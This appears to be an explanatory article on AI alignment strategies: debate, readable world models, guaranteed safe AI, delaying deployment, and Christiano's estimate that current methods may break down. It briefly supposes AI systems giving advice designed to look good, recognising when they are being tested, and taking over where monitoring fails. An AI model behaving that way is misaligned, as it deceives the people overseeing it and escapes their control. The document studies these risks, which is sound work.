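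*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. Even a perfect debate can't help with knowledge that would take too much computation to explain to people. Someone who uses only plans that people can check gives up the benefits of that knowledge, and competitors may not be willing to do the same.

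### Building a world model that people can read

Developers could try to build a system whose world model people can already read, instead of extracting one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in 2025. One part would form theories that explain observations, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty, and the system would not pursue goals of its own. It could also estimate the risk that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that risk was too high.

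In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues described a more formal version of the idea, called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification. An opaque AI could find the plan and even the proof, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. People would have to trust the verifier, the world model and the specification, but not the AI's account of itself.

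The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. A proof that a diamond will stay in its vault offers no protection if the model leaves out the method the thief will use. Suppose the proof limits the chance of theft to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The total chance of theft could then be as high as about 1%. Writing an accurate model may be feasible for a machine with a limited job, but is much harder for an assistant that deals with people and the internet.

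If training fills in the world model, the original problem can return. A variable labelled "the diamond is in the room" might track what people would say about the diamond, and its readable label would make the mistake harder to notice. Readability could also make a system less competitive. DeepMind's team sees some progress on networks designed to be interpretable, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough to use on the most advanced models.

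### Limiting or delaying deployment

People could also keep opaque AI away from decisions where a mistake would be catastrophic, or postpone building more powerful systems. These measures can work even if nobody learns to interpret a network. Amodei writes that opacity already keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, because developers can't fully set the limits of its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm.

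Competition makes such limits hard to maintain. Christiano and colleagues considered avoiding systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but worried that someone would deploy such systems anyway if they proved very effective. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects efforts to buy time to gain months or years, and probably not decades. He thinks a four-year delay of uncontrollable AI is less likely than not, even with dramatic evidence of severe risk.

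The extra time might also be chaotic. People would be busy with immediate threats, and AI advice on strategy might be designed to look good in the short term. Christiano concludes that researchers should develop new approaches in advance. How much a delay helps depends on why extraction failed. If extraction was too expensive, cheaper computation and better methods could solve that. But if the structure is hidden, years of work with the same tools might achieve nothing.

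### Two hopes and an estimate

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues found that people who were optimistic about alignment in practice seemed to hold one of two hopes. The first was that eliciting latent knowledge would be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AI. Training on questions with known answers might be enough to produce honest answers to harder ones, or some other method, such as interpretability, might work. Mismatches between human and machine concepts would then never cause serious trouble.

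The other hope was that people would need only weaker AIs, trained on tasks that break down into pieces people can understand. These AIs could help the world reach a safer position, perhaps by solving alignment themselves. That would require AIs capable enough to find a solution and people able to recognise a good one. Christiano and colleagues had not met anyone who expected the problem to be real but was content to leave it unsolved.

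In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains the August 2026 estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Most current research falls into three groups, and each could fail:

- Research on how training shapes behaviour could fail if capable models end up pursuing whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details.
- Monitoring and control could fail when people can't recognise malicious behaviour even after an AI points it out.
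- Better detection could reveal misalignment that nobody knows how to fix.

Methods in the same group could all fail together, so having many of them offers less protection than it seems to.

One commenter objected that asking whether current methods will keep working makes no sense, because current models already fail to follow human intentions. Christiano replied that methods have broken down when people can no longer use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. By this definition, current methods still work, since he doesn't expect existing systems to take over and thinks developers could apply the methods much more thoroughly.

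The commenter was not convinced that there was much to apply. They argued that most alignment work rewards behaviour that seems good, and that recent security incidents occurred at similar rates in all models despite very different investments in alignment. Christiano counts such training as an existing method and thinks it more likely to help than the commenter does. The simulated security challenges that followed the July incident, however, showed large differences between models, although some of these may be due to models recognising that they were being tested.

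Another commenter asked how the estimate fitted with Christiano's similar overall probability of an AI takeover. Christiano answered that the two numbers measure different things. Developers could apply sound methods badly and lose control, while people whose methods had broken down could still invent new ones or agree not to build uncontrollable AI. For example, if there is a 25% chance that methods break down, and a takeover follows in half of those cases and in 15% of the others, the total chance of a takeover is about 24%. Nearly half of that risk comes from cases where the existing methods could have worked.
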